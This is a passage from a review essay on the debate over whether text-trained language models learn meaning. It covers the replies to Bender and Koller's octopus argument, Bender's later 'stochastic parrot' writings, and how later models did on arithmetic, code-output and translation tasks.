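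Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. It picked out entailed sentences well above chance on standard collections of sentence pairs, and models that predicted text better generally did better on it. The theory predicts that an entailed sentence will be unlikely, but the models gave it a higher probability than other continuations, so the test worked in reverse. The original direction worked only for some constructions, such as sentences with "and" and "or".

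The likely reason is that people repeat themselves and summarize. One restaurant review complains at length that the oysters were watery, then concludes that the writer was fairly disappointed in them. In samples from six kinds of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them, whereas speakers who behaved as the theory assumes would produce at most a few such sentences in 100,000. So the theorem's assumption about speakers is wrong, but the probabilities still contain information about entailment.

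Bender and Koller have two good answers to this work. First, the researchers used sentence pairs that people had already labelled to discover that the test was reversed, and a learner with only text has no such labels. Second, the entailments between sentences do not determine what words refer to. If Ada and Cleo exchanged names and nothing else changed, each name would refer to a different person, but every sentence would entail what it did before.

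### Replies that dispute the definition

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a word can have meaning without reference. Gubelmann's *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024) summarizes the core of their case, which is that meaning comes from a concept's role among other concepts, and that the performance of language models is evidence that they learn such roles. On this view, someone who knows that a widow was once married, and can draw the usual conclusions from that, knows what "widow" means even without having met one. Piantadosi and Hill add that many meaningful words have no identifiable referent. The entailment results fit their view well, because text seems able to reveal relations of this kind.

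The objection that some words have no referents is weak against Bender and Koller, who allow intents to concern abstract or imaginary things. A stronger reply for them is that conceptual roles can be too coarse to distinguish what words refer to. In the first three sentences about the neighbours, "Ada" and "Cleo" have exactly the same role, yet they name different people. More text would separate the roles, but separating them is not enough to know whom either name refers to. Bender and Koller can also say that they had already granted models an incomplete reflection of meaning. But if conceptual role is part of meaning, then text teaches part of meaning, and the learning claim is true only of the rest.

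Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen deny that speakers must personally establish what their words refer to. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on history outside the speaker's head. For example, parents name a baby, other people pick up the name, and strangers who could not recognise the child can still refer to her. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text used for training has a history of this kind, which can connect a model's words to the world. This would settle the problem of the two neighbours, because "Ada" would refer to the woman on the left if the people who wrote the text called her that, whether or not any learner could work it out.

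Bender and Koller could reply that, in Saul Kripke's original account of names, the person who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker meant, and the critics deny that a language model intends anything. Søgaard worries instead that the history is too easy to acquire, since a model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops would have the same history as a good one. Reference inherited in this way also does not amount to much understanding, because the octopus might refer to coconuts when he sends the word "coconut" and still be unable to build a catapult.

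In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, since revised), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a word's history is not enough to ground it. They restate Harnad's symbol grounding problem for systems that compute with vectors, or lists of numbers. They distinguish five kinds of grounding, which link a word to the senses, to other words, to a store of facts, to an understanding shared with a conversation partner, or to the thing it refers to. They argue that only the last, which they call referential grounding, solves the problem, because the others connect one representation to another. They therefore think that adding cameras or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving it.

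On their account, an internal state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Functions come from selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts that pumped blood kept animals alive. Similarly, certain cells in the visual system represent edges because evolution selected them for responding to edges, and they misrepresent when an optical illusion triggers them. Language models meet the first requirement indirectly, because people who dealt with the world wrote their training text. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also carry information about it indirectly, through other people.

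The second requirement is harder to meet, because training on text selects for predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière give two ways a model might still meet it. The first is training on human ratings. If raters prefer accurate answers, this training favours internal states that track the facts, and success no longer depends on linguistic patterns alone. The second is that, even without ratings, predicting text well in limited domains may select for states that track something in the world. For this they rely on research into models' internals.

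Only the second route conflicts with Bender and Koller's argument, because only that route relies on text prediction alone. They could object to the first route that raters reward what they believe. A falsehood that every rater accepts earns the same reward as a truth, so training may select for states that track the raters' approval. This objection is serious, though less so when raters check their facts. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) challenges the account from the opposite direction, asking what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they do not claim that models understand anything.

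Gubelmann goes further and denies that there is a problem to solve. He traces the supposed problem to a theory that people think in an inner language of symbols, which then requires an explanation of how those symbols got their meaning. He sees no reason to suppose that language models have such an inner language. He thinks words get their meaning from shared norms about correct use and don't need to be mapped onto objects. He also adds two islanders to the octopus story, C and D, who are experts and talk only about fighting off bears with sticks. In his version, the octopus could give A good advice after listening to them for long enough, and would need only this additional text to do so.

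The critics can accept much of this view of language and still keep their conclusion. The norms for "coconut" cover actions as well as sentences. Someone who asks for a coconut and receives a mango will call it a mistake, and an octopus on a cable can never take part in that kind of exchange. The example of the experts on bears is harder to answer. It shows that the octopus's failure depends on what the islanders happened to talk about, so Bender and Koller would need a request so new that no amount of earlier conversation could prepare the octopus for it.

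### How the replies fit together

Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions. The positions differ over whether models learn how words relate to one another, whether the models' words refer to things, and what makes those words refer.

| Position | Relations among words | Reference to things | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
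| 3 | Yes | Yes, because the model's layout matches the world's | Søgaard in earlier work |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, through the history of the text | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| 5 | Yes | Only after training on human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |

He suspects that defenders of the first position really hold the second, because it is hard to deny that current models draw correct inferences from text they have never seen. Bender and Koller's remark about an incomplete reflection of meaning suggests he is right about them. The fifth row describes Coelho Mollo and Millière's view less accurately, because their second route to reference needs no feedback.

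Søgaard objects to the fifth position by imagining a model so good that training on feedback changes none of its parameters. The models before and after training are identical, yet the position implies that only one of them refers to anything, and the same goes for every copy. He finds this absurd. It will trouble people less if they think a thing's function depends on its history, because that view already implies that two physically identical organs can differ in function if only one has the right history.

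Søgaard himself now defends a sixth position, which combines the third and fourth. Colour words may get their reference mainly from matching structure, and proper names mainly from the history of their use. The combination is attractive because, in the example of the three neighbours, structure narrows six mappings to two, and the naming of Ada decides between them. But Bender and Koller asked what a learner could find out. A learner can discover structure and use it, whereas a name's history may determine who Ada is without the learner finding out.

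### Ideal learners and trained ones

The proof that assertions suffice for transparent languages assumes a learner that can ask unlimited questions and take unlimited time. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), Wu, Merrill and colleagues tested whether ordinary training achieves anything similar. They built a language of logical formulas from T, F, "and", "or" and "not", and trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 on hundreds of millions of true equations, such as (T and F) = (F or F), none of which had a bare T or F on either side. The network then evaluated new formulas by choosing T or F to complete an equation, and was right 97% of the time. They present this as an answer to Bender and Koller's remark that simple arithmetic is beyond any pure language model.

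It answers that remark well, but not the learning claim. Every equation in the training data stays true if T means false, F means true, and "and" and "or" swap meanings. The network would score 97% on either reading. It has learned which formulas go together but, like the learner who cannot tell Ada from Cleo, it has no way to determine which symbol stands for truth.

The success also depended on the data. Wu and his colleagues had to add equations such as a = a, and a reversed copy of each equation, before a probe could tell whether two formulas had the same value. When they changed the language so that "not" could alter the meaning of symbols elsewhere in a formula, the score on completing equations fell to 91%, and the score of a second network, trained to fill in gaps, fell to chance. English has similar complications. Lois Lane may believe that Superman is a hero without believing it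 of Clark Kent, although both names refer to the same man. The largest GPT-2 and BERT models represented the difference no better than chance on sentences of this kind. Those models date from 2018 and 2019, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

An impossibility proof needs as much care when applied to real systems. The learner in the second theorem fails because it must be right about every n, however large. Merrill and colleagues note that their definition allows no errors, a standard that people who understand a language do not meet either. A trained model could fail on some enormous number and still be right about every program anyone writes. To support the learning claim, a proof would have to show that text leaves even an ideal learner badly wrong about ordinary cases. The swapped neighbours show how this can happen with reference in a very small language, but nobody has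 shown that it happens in a corpus the size of the web.

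## What the critics published from 2021 to 2026

By the time most of these replies appeared, the critics were better known for another paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell presented in March 2021 at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The paper was already in the news because a dispute over it had ended with Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020, and because Google had dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. Bender's list of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, includes headlines about both departures.

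### Energy, data and bias

The paper's subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" BERT had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. By early 2021 Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters, more than 4,000 times as many, and had been trained on 745 gigabytes. Most of the paper is about the problems this growth causes and whom they affect. The denial that models understand takes up less than two of the ten pages before the references.

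*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* takes its energy estimates from Emma Strubell and colleagues. Training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Such a search cost about $150,000 in computing for each gain of 0.1 points on a standard translation score. Bender and her co-authors ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the environmental harm from English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, their language.

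The longest discussion in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concerns training data. OpenAI built GPT-2's collection from pages that Reddit users linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit users in the United States were men. The developers of another collection discarded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual. This removes pornography, but also pages where gay and transgender people use some of those words about themselves. If nobody updates a collection, a model trained on it can also keep reflecting society as it was when the text was gathered. The paper recommends collecting only as much text as the developers can document.

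None of this depends on whether models understand language. A model that understood every word would still need electricity and could still learn contempt for women from its training text.

Other harms in the paper arise because readers take fluent text for a person's considered words, when nobody is answerable for it. For example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". According to the paper, such errors will be even harder to notice in longer, more fluent passages. The paper also cites researchers who got GPT-3 to write as a conspiracy theorist, a technique extremists could use to fill a message board with posts from invented supporters.

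### The parrot passage

The paper first denies understanding in a discussion of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. BERT had set records on several meant to measure language understanding. Bender and her co-authors write that "no actual language understanding is taking place", because models do worse when researchers remove accidental clues from the tests, and because the training data contain only form, as Bender and Koller had argued. The description claim therefore rests partly on test results and partly on the learning claim.

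The introduction also claims that language models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". Unlike the octopus paper, it gives no example of a task beyond this limit, which makes the claim even harder to refute.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes a page later, where the paper explains why the output seems to make sense. GPT-3 had been given a question about a Russian mercenary group, and it continued in question-and-answer form, producing a detailed biography of the group's leader. The paper calls such text only "seemingly" coherent. Readers guess at the beliefs and aims of whoever wrote a text, even a stranger who wrote it long ago, so they also read a purpose into a machine's text, as A did with the octopus's messages.

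"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says that a language model's output lacks communicative intent, "any model of the world, or any model of the reader's state ...". It argues that a language model, whatever readers may think, is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

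The denial of a world model goes further than the octopus argument required. It is a claim about what is inside the network, so researchers can look for evidence against it. The paper's reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This supports the denial of a world model less well than it supports the other two denials, because training text contains many descriptions of the world.

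By 2021 developers could already steer a model towards a topic or style by placing it inside a larger program. In a footnote, the paper denies that this amounts to communicative intent, and suggests asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. By that test, intent depends partly on social arrangements, because a company could bring its chatbot closer to passing by accepting responsibility for the chatbot's statements, without changing the model.

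The paper does not call for an end to language models. It notes that they have improved speech recognition, which can provide captions for deaf people, and suggests watermarking synthetic text so that others can detect it. Its conclusion is harsher about machines that imitate people, calling work on synthetic human behaviour a "bright line" in the ethics of AI.

### Articles and talks around the arrival of ChatGPT

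At first Bender still gave the paper's practical concerns at least as much attention as its denial of understanding. Tyler Wells Lynch wrote up her lecture at Northeastern University in January 2022 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, emphasizing emissions, bias and the neglect of languages with little digital text.

Bender's newspaper articles dealt more with how programs can appear to have minds. In May 2022, she urged readers of *The Seattle Times* not to be "dazzled" by claims of artificial intelligence. In June, days after the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, she wrote in *The Guardian* that human-like programs abuse people's empathy. In December, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, she and the information scientist Chirag Shah published "All-knowing machines are a fantasy".

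In one of her blog posts, Bender answered Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher. In December 2021 he had compared language models to deafblind people, arguing that nobody needs any particular sense to form concepts. Bender repeated her answer in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026), a lecture at the University of Washington. She said that he could not show that models have inner lives or relationships, and that the comparison dehumanizes deafblind people. His argument about what concepts require is closer to the learning claim than her answer, which concerns what makes someone a person.

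During 2023 Bender focused increasingly on when anyone should use these systems. In her September talk, *ChatGP-why* (2023), she went from form and meaning to the risks of scale, then asked when synthetic text is "safe, appropriate, and desirable". In her lecture at the Toronto children's hospital that November, she applied a list of criteria to sample medical uses. She and Hanna had begun writing together by then, and in August they published the article "'AI' Hurts Consumers and Workers — and Isn't Intelligent".

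Bender accepts that statistics about words contain some information about their meanings. In slides for an audience of linguists (Bender 2024), she says that words with similar distributions tend to have similar meanings, so distribution gives a clue to similarity of meaning. She adds that the same statistics also carry biases and much else, but "nothing like understanding".

### "Just by chance"

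On 12 November 2024, Bender gave a public lecture at Harvey Mudd College in California. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* quotes her as saying that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that its users might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball. The remark also appears in her slides for the lecture, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender, 2024).

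A Magic 8 Ball is a toy that shows one of twenty stock answers, whatever the question. If chatbots were like it in this respect, they would be right about as often as someone guessing, so the remark, taken literally, is a strong claim about performance. But the same slides describe a search chatbot that is correct 95% of the time, too often to be guessing, as arguably more dangerous than one that is correct half the time, presumably because its users would stop checking.

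The remark fits the rest of the lecture better if "by chance" describes how the system arrives at an answer. On this reading, the system produces likely words, and a likely answer is often also true, but nothing in the process aims at truth. That is a version of the description claim, and it is compatible with any rate of success. Whether it is right depends partly on post-training. Bender acknowledges in her slides that developers design ChatGPT to produce plausible continuations that are also "likely to get high scores from human raters". Such ratings can favour true answers, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, but Bender still writes that a language model learns only which letters and punctuation are likely to come next.

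The slides also shorten the parrot definition, keeping "haphazardly" but dropping the words about probabilistic information. Someone who read only the slide's version would think the stitching was more random than the 2021 paper described.

Bender gave little credit to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the question. She said that papier-mâché made from good documents is still papier-mâché. She also argued that even a search chatbot with perfect accuracy would be a bad way to find information, an objection that would apply equally to a machine that understood everything. People who receive a finished answer, she argued, get no practice in refining the question, comparing what different sources offer or judging where each source comes from.

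A month later, in the WHYY radio segment *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, she called the parrot phrase "a way to make vivid the notion" that the systems do not understand.

### The debate with Sébastien Bubeck

On 25 March 2025 Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, before an audience in California. Bubeck had led the 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", about an early version of GPT-4, while at Microsoft. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), the moderator asked them whether language models really understand or only mimic their training data.

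Bender said that a chatbot makes sense to its users only because they make sense of it. She also said that the claim that a language model understands is extraordinary and requires extraordinary evidence, including open access to the relevant data. Without that access, a test of text input and output might only measure how closely the system models its training data. The octopus paper argued a priori, so it did not need to ask for evidence. Bender's demand for open data suggests that evidence could in principle count, although she did not say what would be enough.

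Bubeck pointed to progress in mathematics, from secondary-school questions to problems that no human could solve alone. But he did not think that benchmarks show understanding either. He said that people can judge it only by talking with a system at length and seeing how deep it can go, since understanding is "in the eye of the beholder". The 2021 paper had used the same phrase about coherence, but to warn readers that the sense they found in the text was their own.

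When the moderator raised ARC, a set of reasoning puzzles that some present as a measure of general intelligence, Bender replied that any benchmark is a selection that leaves out the rest of the world. She said that people take exams to measure what they understand, not how well someone has built them for a task. Bubeck agreed to some extent. He ended by calling language models both parrot and spark, and said the balance was shifting. Bender ended by urging people to refuse synthetic text in schools, hospitals and courts, where she considered it worse than nothing.

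### *The AI Con*

Bender and Hanna published *The AI Con*, a book for general readers, in May 2025. It argues that companies use exaggerated claims about AI to attract money, weaken workers and push automation into public services. The excerpts listed on Bender's media page cover government officials who hand their work to chatbots, the hidden labour behind AI products, and the promise of artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do any intellectual work a person can.

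The book calls a language model a "synthetic text extruding machine", a term Bender had used at Harvey Mudd. To extrude is to force material through a shaped opening, as factories do to make plastic pipe. The word suggests bulk output with no author, unlike verbs such as "write" or "answer", which imply that somebody means something.

Bender and Hanna also treat "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term. Bender gives the full reasoning in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). John McCarthy coined the term in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, as a single label for a mixture of research problems. It now covers software that predicts protein shapes, plays chess, matches photographs of faces or produces text. Bender argues that using one name for all of these suggests a single, flexible machine, when they are separate systems built for separate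 purposes. When she wrote this, chatbots were already translating, coding and describing images within one model, and in her list she does not address how far such a model differs from the separate systems.

Reviewers disagreed about the book. *The Guardian* headed Steven Poole's review "debunking myths of the AI revolution", and *Science* headed Pablo Tagarro's "Forget the future, AI is causing harm now". According to the headline of Luke Munn's review in *The Conversation*, the book punctures the hype and proposes ways to resist. *New Scientist* called it "a one-sided attempt to puncture the AI bubble" in the headline of Alex Wilkins's review. The commentary "Large language models have learned to use language" attacked the book's denial that language models understand. The favourable headlines are about hype and harm, and most of what the book says on those subjects could be true even if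 the commentary were right.

### The restatements of 2026

In her encyclopedia article, which she finished in January 2026, Bender describes AI in turn as a research field, a parlour trick, an ideology and a way to hide human labour. The section on the parlour trick compares today's chatbots with ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from 1966. ELIZA played a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions, so "You hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum was shocked that people confided in it. Bender acknowledges that language models are more complex and encode linguistic information by processing text instead of following hand-written rules. But she writes that, at a fundamental level, they too are "only manipulating linguistic form".

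Bender also makes a testable claim about performance in the article. She borrows two sentences from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence", and the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". A French translator has to decide who "they" are, because the pronoun for the police is the feminine singular *elle* and the pronoun for the protestors is usually *ils*. Bender grants that surface patterns in text can approximate this choice, but holds that in general it requires understanding the text and knowing about the society the text describes.

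In a footnote, Bender responds to the objection that models do well on tests of reasoning. Her "alternative hypothesis" is that the system is modelling how words are distributed, and the people testing it interpret the result as reasoning. She argues that claims about a system's capabilities remain unsupported until someone has a theory of how it beats random guessing. This assumes that the system does beat random guessing, which is hard to reconcile with the literal reading of "just by chance". Bender also mentions training on human ratings in the article's section on hidden labour, as work that poorly paid people do, but she does not discuss whether it changes what a model learns.

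In her February lecture, Bender put more weight on what happens between people, and so required more for understanding than the 2020 definition did. In her example, someone wondering whether to take an umbrella asks if it is raining, and the other person says yes. When the first says, "Oh, so you do think I should take my umbrella," the other replies, "I didn't say that." Grammar and vocabulary give only the conventional meaning of "yes". Common sense and the rest of the conversation determine what the person answering has committed to, and further reasoning determines what follows from it. Bender's slides conclude that "the meaning is not in the text", and that machines are not designed to be in relationships or to make meaning jointly with anyone.

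The lecture also lists questions for sceptical consumers, including whether there is any reason to think that the input contains enough information to produce accurate output. This question extends the octopus argument to any product, including software said to detect criminality from a photograph of someone's face.

In March 2026 Mitchell published a post titled "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot". Bender followed in May with "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions", which says that the phrase is a description and not an empirical hypothesis. If so, no experiment was meant to confirm it. But a description can be inaccurate, and the 2021 paper cited test results to support its denial of understanding.

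On 30 June *IEEE Spectrum* published an interview with Bender by Gwendolyn Rak. According to AInauten's summary, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, Bender said that the phrase had only ever referred to language models that generate synthetic text, not to all AI, and that she had not meant it as an insult. She also said that the paper covered environmental costs, bias and careless data collection.

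Sympathetic writers have also started to limit where they apply the phrase. In *on flocks*, the artist Eryk Salvaggio says he is "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for systems of several agents working together, and prefers "stochastic flocks". He cites an Anthropic diagram of how the agents in its programming tool Claude Code fit together. In October, Salvaggio (2026) still gave the 2021 passage a close reading in *🎯🦜*, where he calls the analogy "an increasingly contested analogy".

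The description claim appears in all the main texts, while the other two come and go.

| Date | Text | Claims | Wording or grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* | Performance, learning, description | Models succeed only where form is enough; the data are only form; no intent or world model |
| November 2024 | Bender, Harvey Mudd lecture | Learning, description; performance if taken literally | Correct output is "just by chance" |
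| March 2025 | Debate with Bubeck, as told by the Computer History Museum | Learning, description | Training covers only the form of words; understanding is the extraordinary claim |
| May 2025 | *The AI Con* | Description | Neither understanding nor communicative intent |
| January 2026 | Bender, encyclopedia article | Performance, description | Some pronouns require understanding; models only manipulate form |
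| February 2026 | Bender, Washington lecture | Learning, description | A learner with only form learns only patterns in form |
| May 2026 | "Frequently Unasked Questions" | Description | The phrase describes and is no empirical hypothesis |
| June 2026 | *IEEE Spectrum* interview, as told by AInauten | Description | Fluent patterns without understanding, in language models only |

### Koller's separate course

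Koller continued to work on language models as a computational linguist, and his public tone is quite different. The abstract of his 2026 lecture at the University of Potsdam, *LLMs for language and reasoning* (Koller, 2026), says that language models "have revolutionized many fields of artificial intelligence", including his own. He finds it hard not to be impressed by the text and program code they generate, and says that they seem to encode more knowledge about the world than any earlier system. But he also says that they hallucinate, meaning that they state invented things as fact, and that their "knowledge" (his quotation marks) is faulty and inconsistent.

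He still holds a version of the learning claim. In the abstract, he promises to argue that the way developers train these models "cannot, in principle, lead to human-level language understanding". "Human-level" leaves room for a lesser kind of understanding, which Bender's phrase "neither understanding nor communicative intent" does not. He also claims more than he did in 2020, because his example is ChatGPT, whose post-training puts it outside the octopus argument as written. The abstract does not make clear whether he thinks the later stages of training fail to supply what was missing or is referring only to the underlying text prediction.

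Koller treats reasoning as a question for research. He planned to use recent results to discuss how far the models can reason, and to offer "a balanced picture". In her encyclopedia article from the same year, Bender puts "reasoning" in quotation marks and suggests that the people running the tests are reading it into the output.

The abstract has none of the vocabulary of *The AI Con*. Koller uses "artificial intelligence" as the ordinary name of a field and mentions neither parrots nor extruded text. He is not among the co-authors named in Bender's list of opinion pieces, who include Hanna, Gebru, Mitchell and Shah.

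## Later models on the tasks that text-only systems were expected to fail

In the appendices to their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on two tasks, responding to the islander's plea for help against a bear and completing a simple sum, and printed its first five continuations for each. The paper also discusses three tasks that they did not test: giving the output of a program, answering questions about a photograph, and translating without having seen any translations. Later models' results on these five tasks are the most direct evidence about the performance claim.

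### What GPT-2 wrote

Given only the plea, an online demo of GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Bender and Koller then wrote a more helpful opening for a version with 774 million parameters, in which a man called Robinson asks a survivalist what to do about the bear and the survivalist begins to reply. In one continuation, the advice was to take a stick, punch the bear and run to the store. In another, it was to strap the sticks to one's chest. A third included the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt" and turned into a news report about a grizzly at a medical centre. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to hug the bear and die.

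GPT-2 answered "Three plus five equals" with seven, six, ten and five. In the remaining continuation, it treated the words as the end of a line of dialogue and gave no number. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". No other prediction in the paper is as easy to refute, because this one names a single easy task and covers every model trained only to predict text.

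Bender and Koller attributed the useless bear advice to GPT-2's ignorance of what the words meant. *To Dissect an Octopus* gives another possible reason, that GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages and nobody had trained it to give correct answers. People may well write "pigs fly" more often than "pigs walk", so a good predictor of text will sometimes rate the falsehood as more likely. A story about Robinson and a bear may also be more likely to continue with a joke than with sound advice. This makes GPT-2's failures poor evidence about whether it understood meaning, though it doesn't show that GPT-2 could add.

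### Sums on GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and Bender and Koller presented their paper that July. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the version of GPT-2 they had used. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, so it met Bender and Koller's definition of a language model.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers set GPT-3 2,000 random problems of each kind and counted only exact answers. They tried it both with and without a few solved examples at the start of the prompt, which do not change the model's parameters. *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists the scores for addition:

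| Digits in each number | Correct without examples | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 80.4% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 9.3% |

The scores without examples matter most because Bender and Koller had allowed that a cue in the prompt might carry information beyond pure form. Without examples, GPT-3 still solved about three quarters of the two-digit sums, nearly all of which are harder than three plus five.

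Memorised answers can explain little of this. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. They could have missed sums in other formats, such as tables. But GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculating rather than in looking up an answer.

GPT-3's sharp drop in accuracy on longer numbers is harder to reconcile with a real grasp of addition, since a child who has learned to carry can add five-digit numbers almost as reliably as three-digit ones. Notation caused part of the trouble, because GPT-3 received numbers in irregular chunks of digits. The blogger Gwern Branwen reports in *GPT 3* that adding commas to the numbers greatly improved its arithmetic.

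Later base models no longer had this weakness, at least on simple sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four that had no instruction tuning or special training in arithmetic. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 got every addition right, OLMo 2 7B scored 99.0%, and Gemma 2 9B scored 98.5%.

The prediction about arithmetic was therefore wrong. The models may well have learned from the many worked sums on the web, which provide information about arithmetic much as unit tests do about code. A defender could cite this in reply, but the 2020 definition of a language model concerns the training task and does not exclude text with sums in it.

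### The bear with GPT-3

Branwen also put several of the 2020 prompts to GPT-3. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, it got the arithmetic right and, "with some cajoling", produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Julian Michael, who wrote the essay, thought GPT-3 was roughly recalling the National Park Service's advice on wildlife, whereas the story was meant to show someone inventing a solution to a new problem. He added that if Branwen had to engineer the prompt so carefully, GPT-3 would not be much help in an emergency.

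Branwen attributes such difficulties to the person writing the prompt. A heading in *GPT 3* reads "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". This is a fair warning against inferring too much from GPT-2's failures, but successes also need careful interpretation. When Branwen generated poems with GPT-3, he estimated that he had to read three to five to find one worth showing. Someone who picks the best of five answers has supplied some of the judgement, and A would have no time to do that while being chased by a bear.

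The task is also badly specified. Park rangers in North America generally tell people to fight back against a black bear but to play dead if a grizzly attacks defensively, so the sticks could help in one case and make things worse in the other. A does not say what kind of bear it is, and Bender and Koller never say what a good answer would have been. Chatbots in 2026 can readily explain the difference between the two kinds of bear, but they have had years of post-training, and this advice is easy to find online.

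### Predicting what a program will print

Researchers have replaced the thought experiment about code with many actual tests, mostly in Python instead of Java. The model receives a program and an input and must give the exact output without running any code.

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) tested models on 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines in *CRUXEval*. GPT-4 predicted 81% of the outputs correctly when it wrote out its reasoning first, while Meta's Code Llama 34B predicted 46%. Meta then built a model to learn how programs run, described in *CWM* (2025), and included records of running Python programs in its training text. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports that this model scored 85.0% on the same functions. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the model's failures.

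A comparison from Meta's project bears more closely on the Java argument. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, report that a model with 8 billion parameters scored 44.6% without the records of running programs and 73.9% with them. Those records connect code to what it does, a connection that Bender and Koller withheld from their Java model. The 29-point gain suggests that they were right to think it important. But a model could not get nearly half of these outputs exactly right by guessing, so they were wrong if they thought that nothing could be learned without it. Ordinary code does come with unit tests and comments that give results, however, so neither score measures what a model would learn from code stripped of both.

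Chen and colleagues tested current models on longer programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. One program reads a string of zeros and ones, updates two counters at each character and adds one of them to a running total. For the string 00110, the total after each character is 0, 1, 3, 5 and 9. For "01" repeated 501 times, the program runs its loop 1,002 times and prints 251502. The researchers asked the models for the final output on a short and a long input, and for the values of certain variables partway through the long run and just after the loop ends.

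| Model and setting | Short input | Long input | Values inside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

The best models can work out what most of these programs will print if they can reason at length before answering, much as a human programmer would want to work through the code on paper. They did far worse on a long library routine for finding the minimum-cost flow through a network, where the best setting answered 6 of 120 questions correctly.

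### Photographs and translations

Chatbots now answer questions like the one about jumping dogs, but their developers trained them on pictures linked to text. The thought experiment allowed only text and a separate set of pictures, and no one has tested it in that form. Søgaard's matching of words to images came closest to a test, but he used some labelled pictures.

GPT-3, which was trained without pictures, showed that a model can learn something about appearances from text. Branwen reports in *GPT 3* that Harley Turan got it to give plausible colour codes for emoji. These codes specify a shade on a web page by its amounts of red, green and blue. The code for a lemon is still text, though, and GPT-3 could not have picked out a lemon in a photograph.

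Bender and Koller did not predict that text-only systems would fail at translation, and they said in advance that success would show only that translation needs no understanding. Large language models translate well, but their training text includes paired examples, since many passages on the web appear alongside their translations. GPT-3 needed no separate training on the task. Branwen reports that Reynolds and McDonell found in 2021 that a bare prompt with the labels "French" and "English" worked better than OpenAI's prompt with ten examples.

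### Which stage of training deserves the credit

The systems with the best scores have had post-training, and many take images, so they are not language models in the 2020 sense. During post-training, for instance, Meta's code model received a reward of 1 when its program passed every test and −1 otherwise, according to *CWM*.

The later models' success still counts against the performance claim as critics later used it. In 2026 Bender described chatbots, even after post-training, as systems that only manipulate linguistic form. If such a system can predict what a new program will print, then either manipulating form is enough for that task or the system is doing something more.

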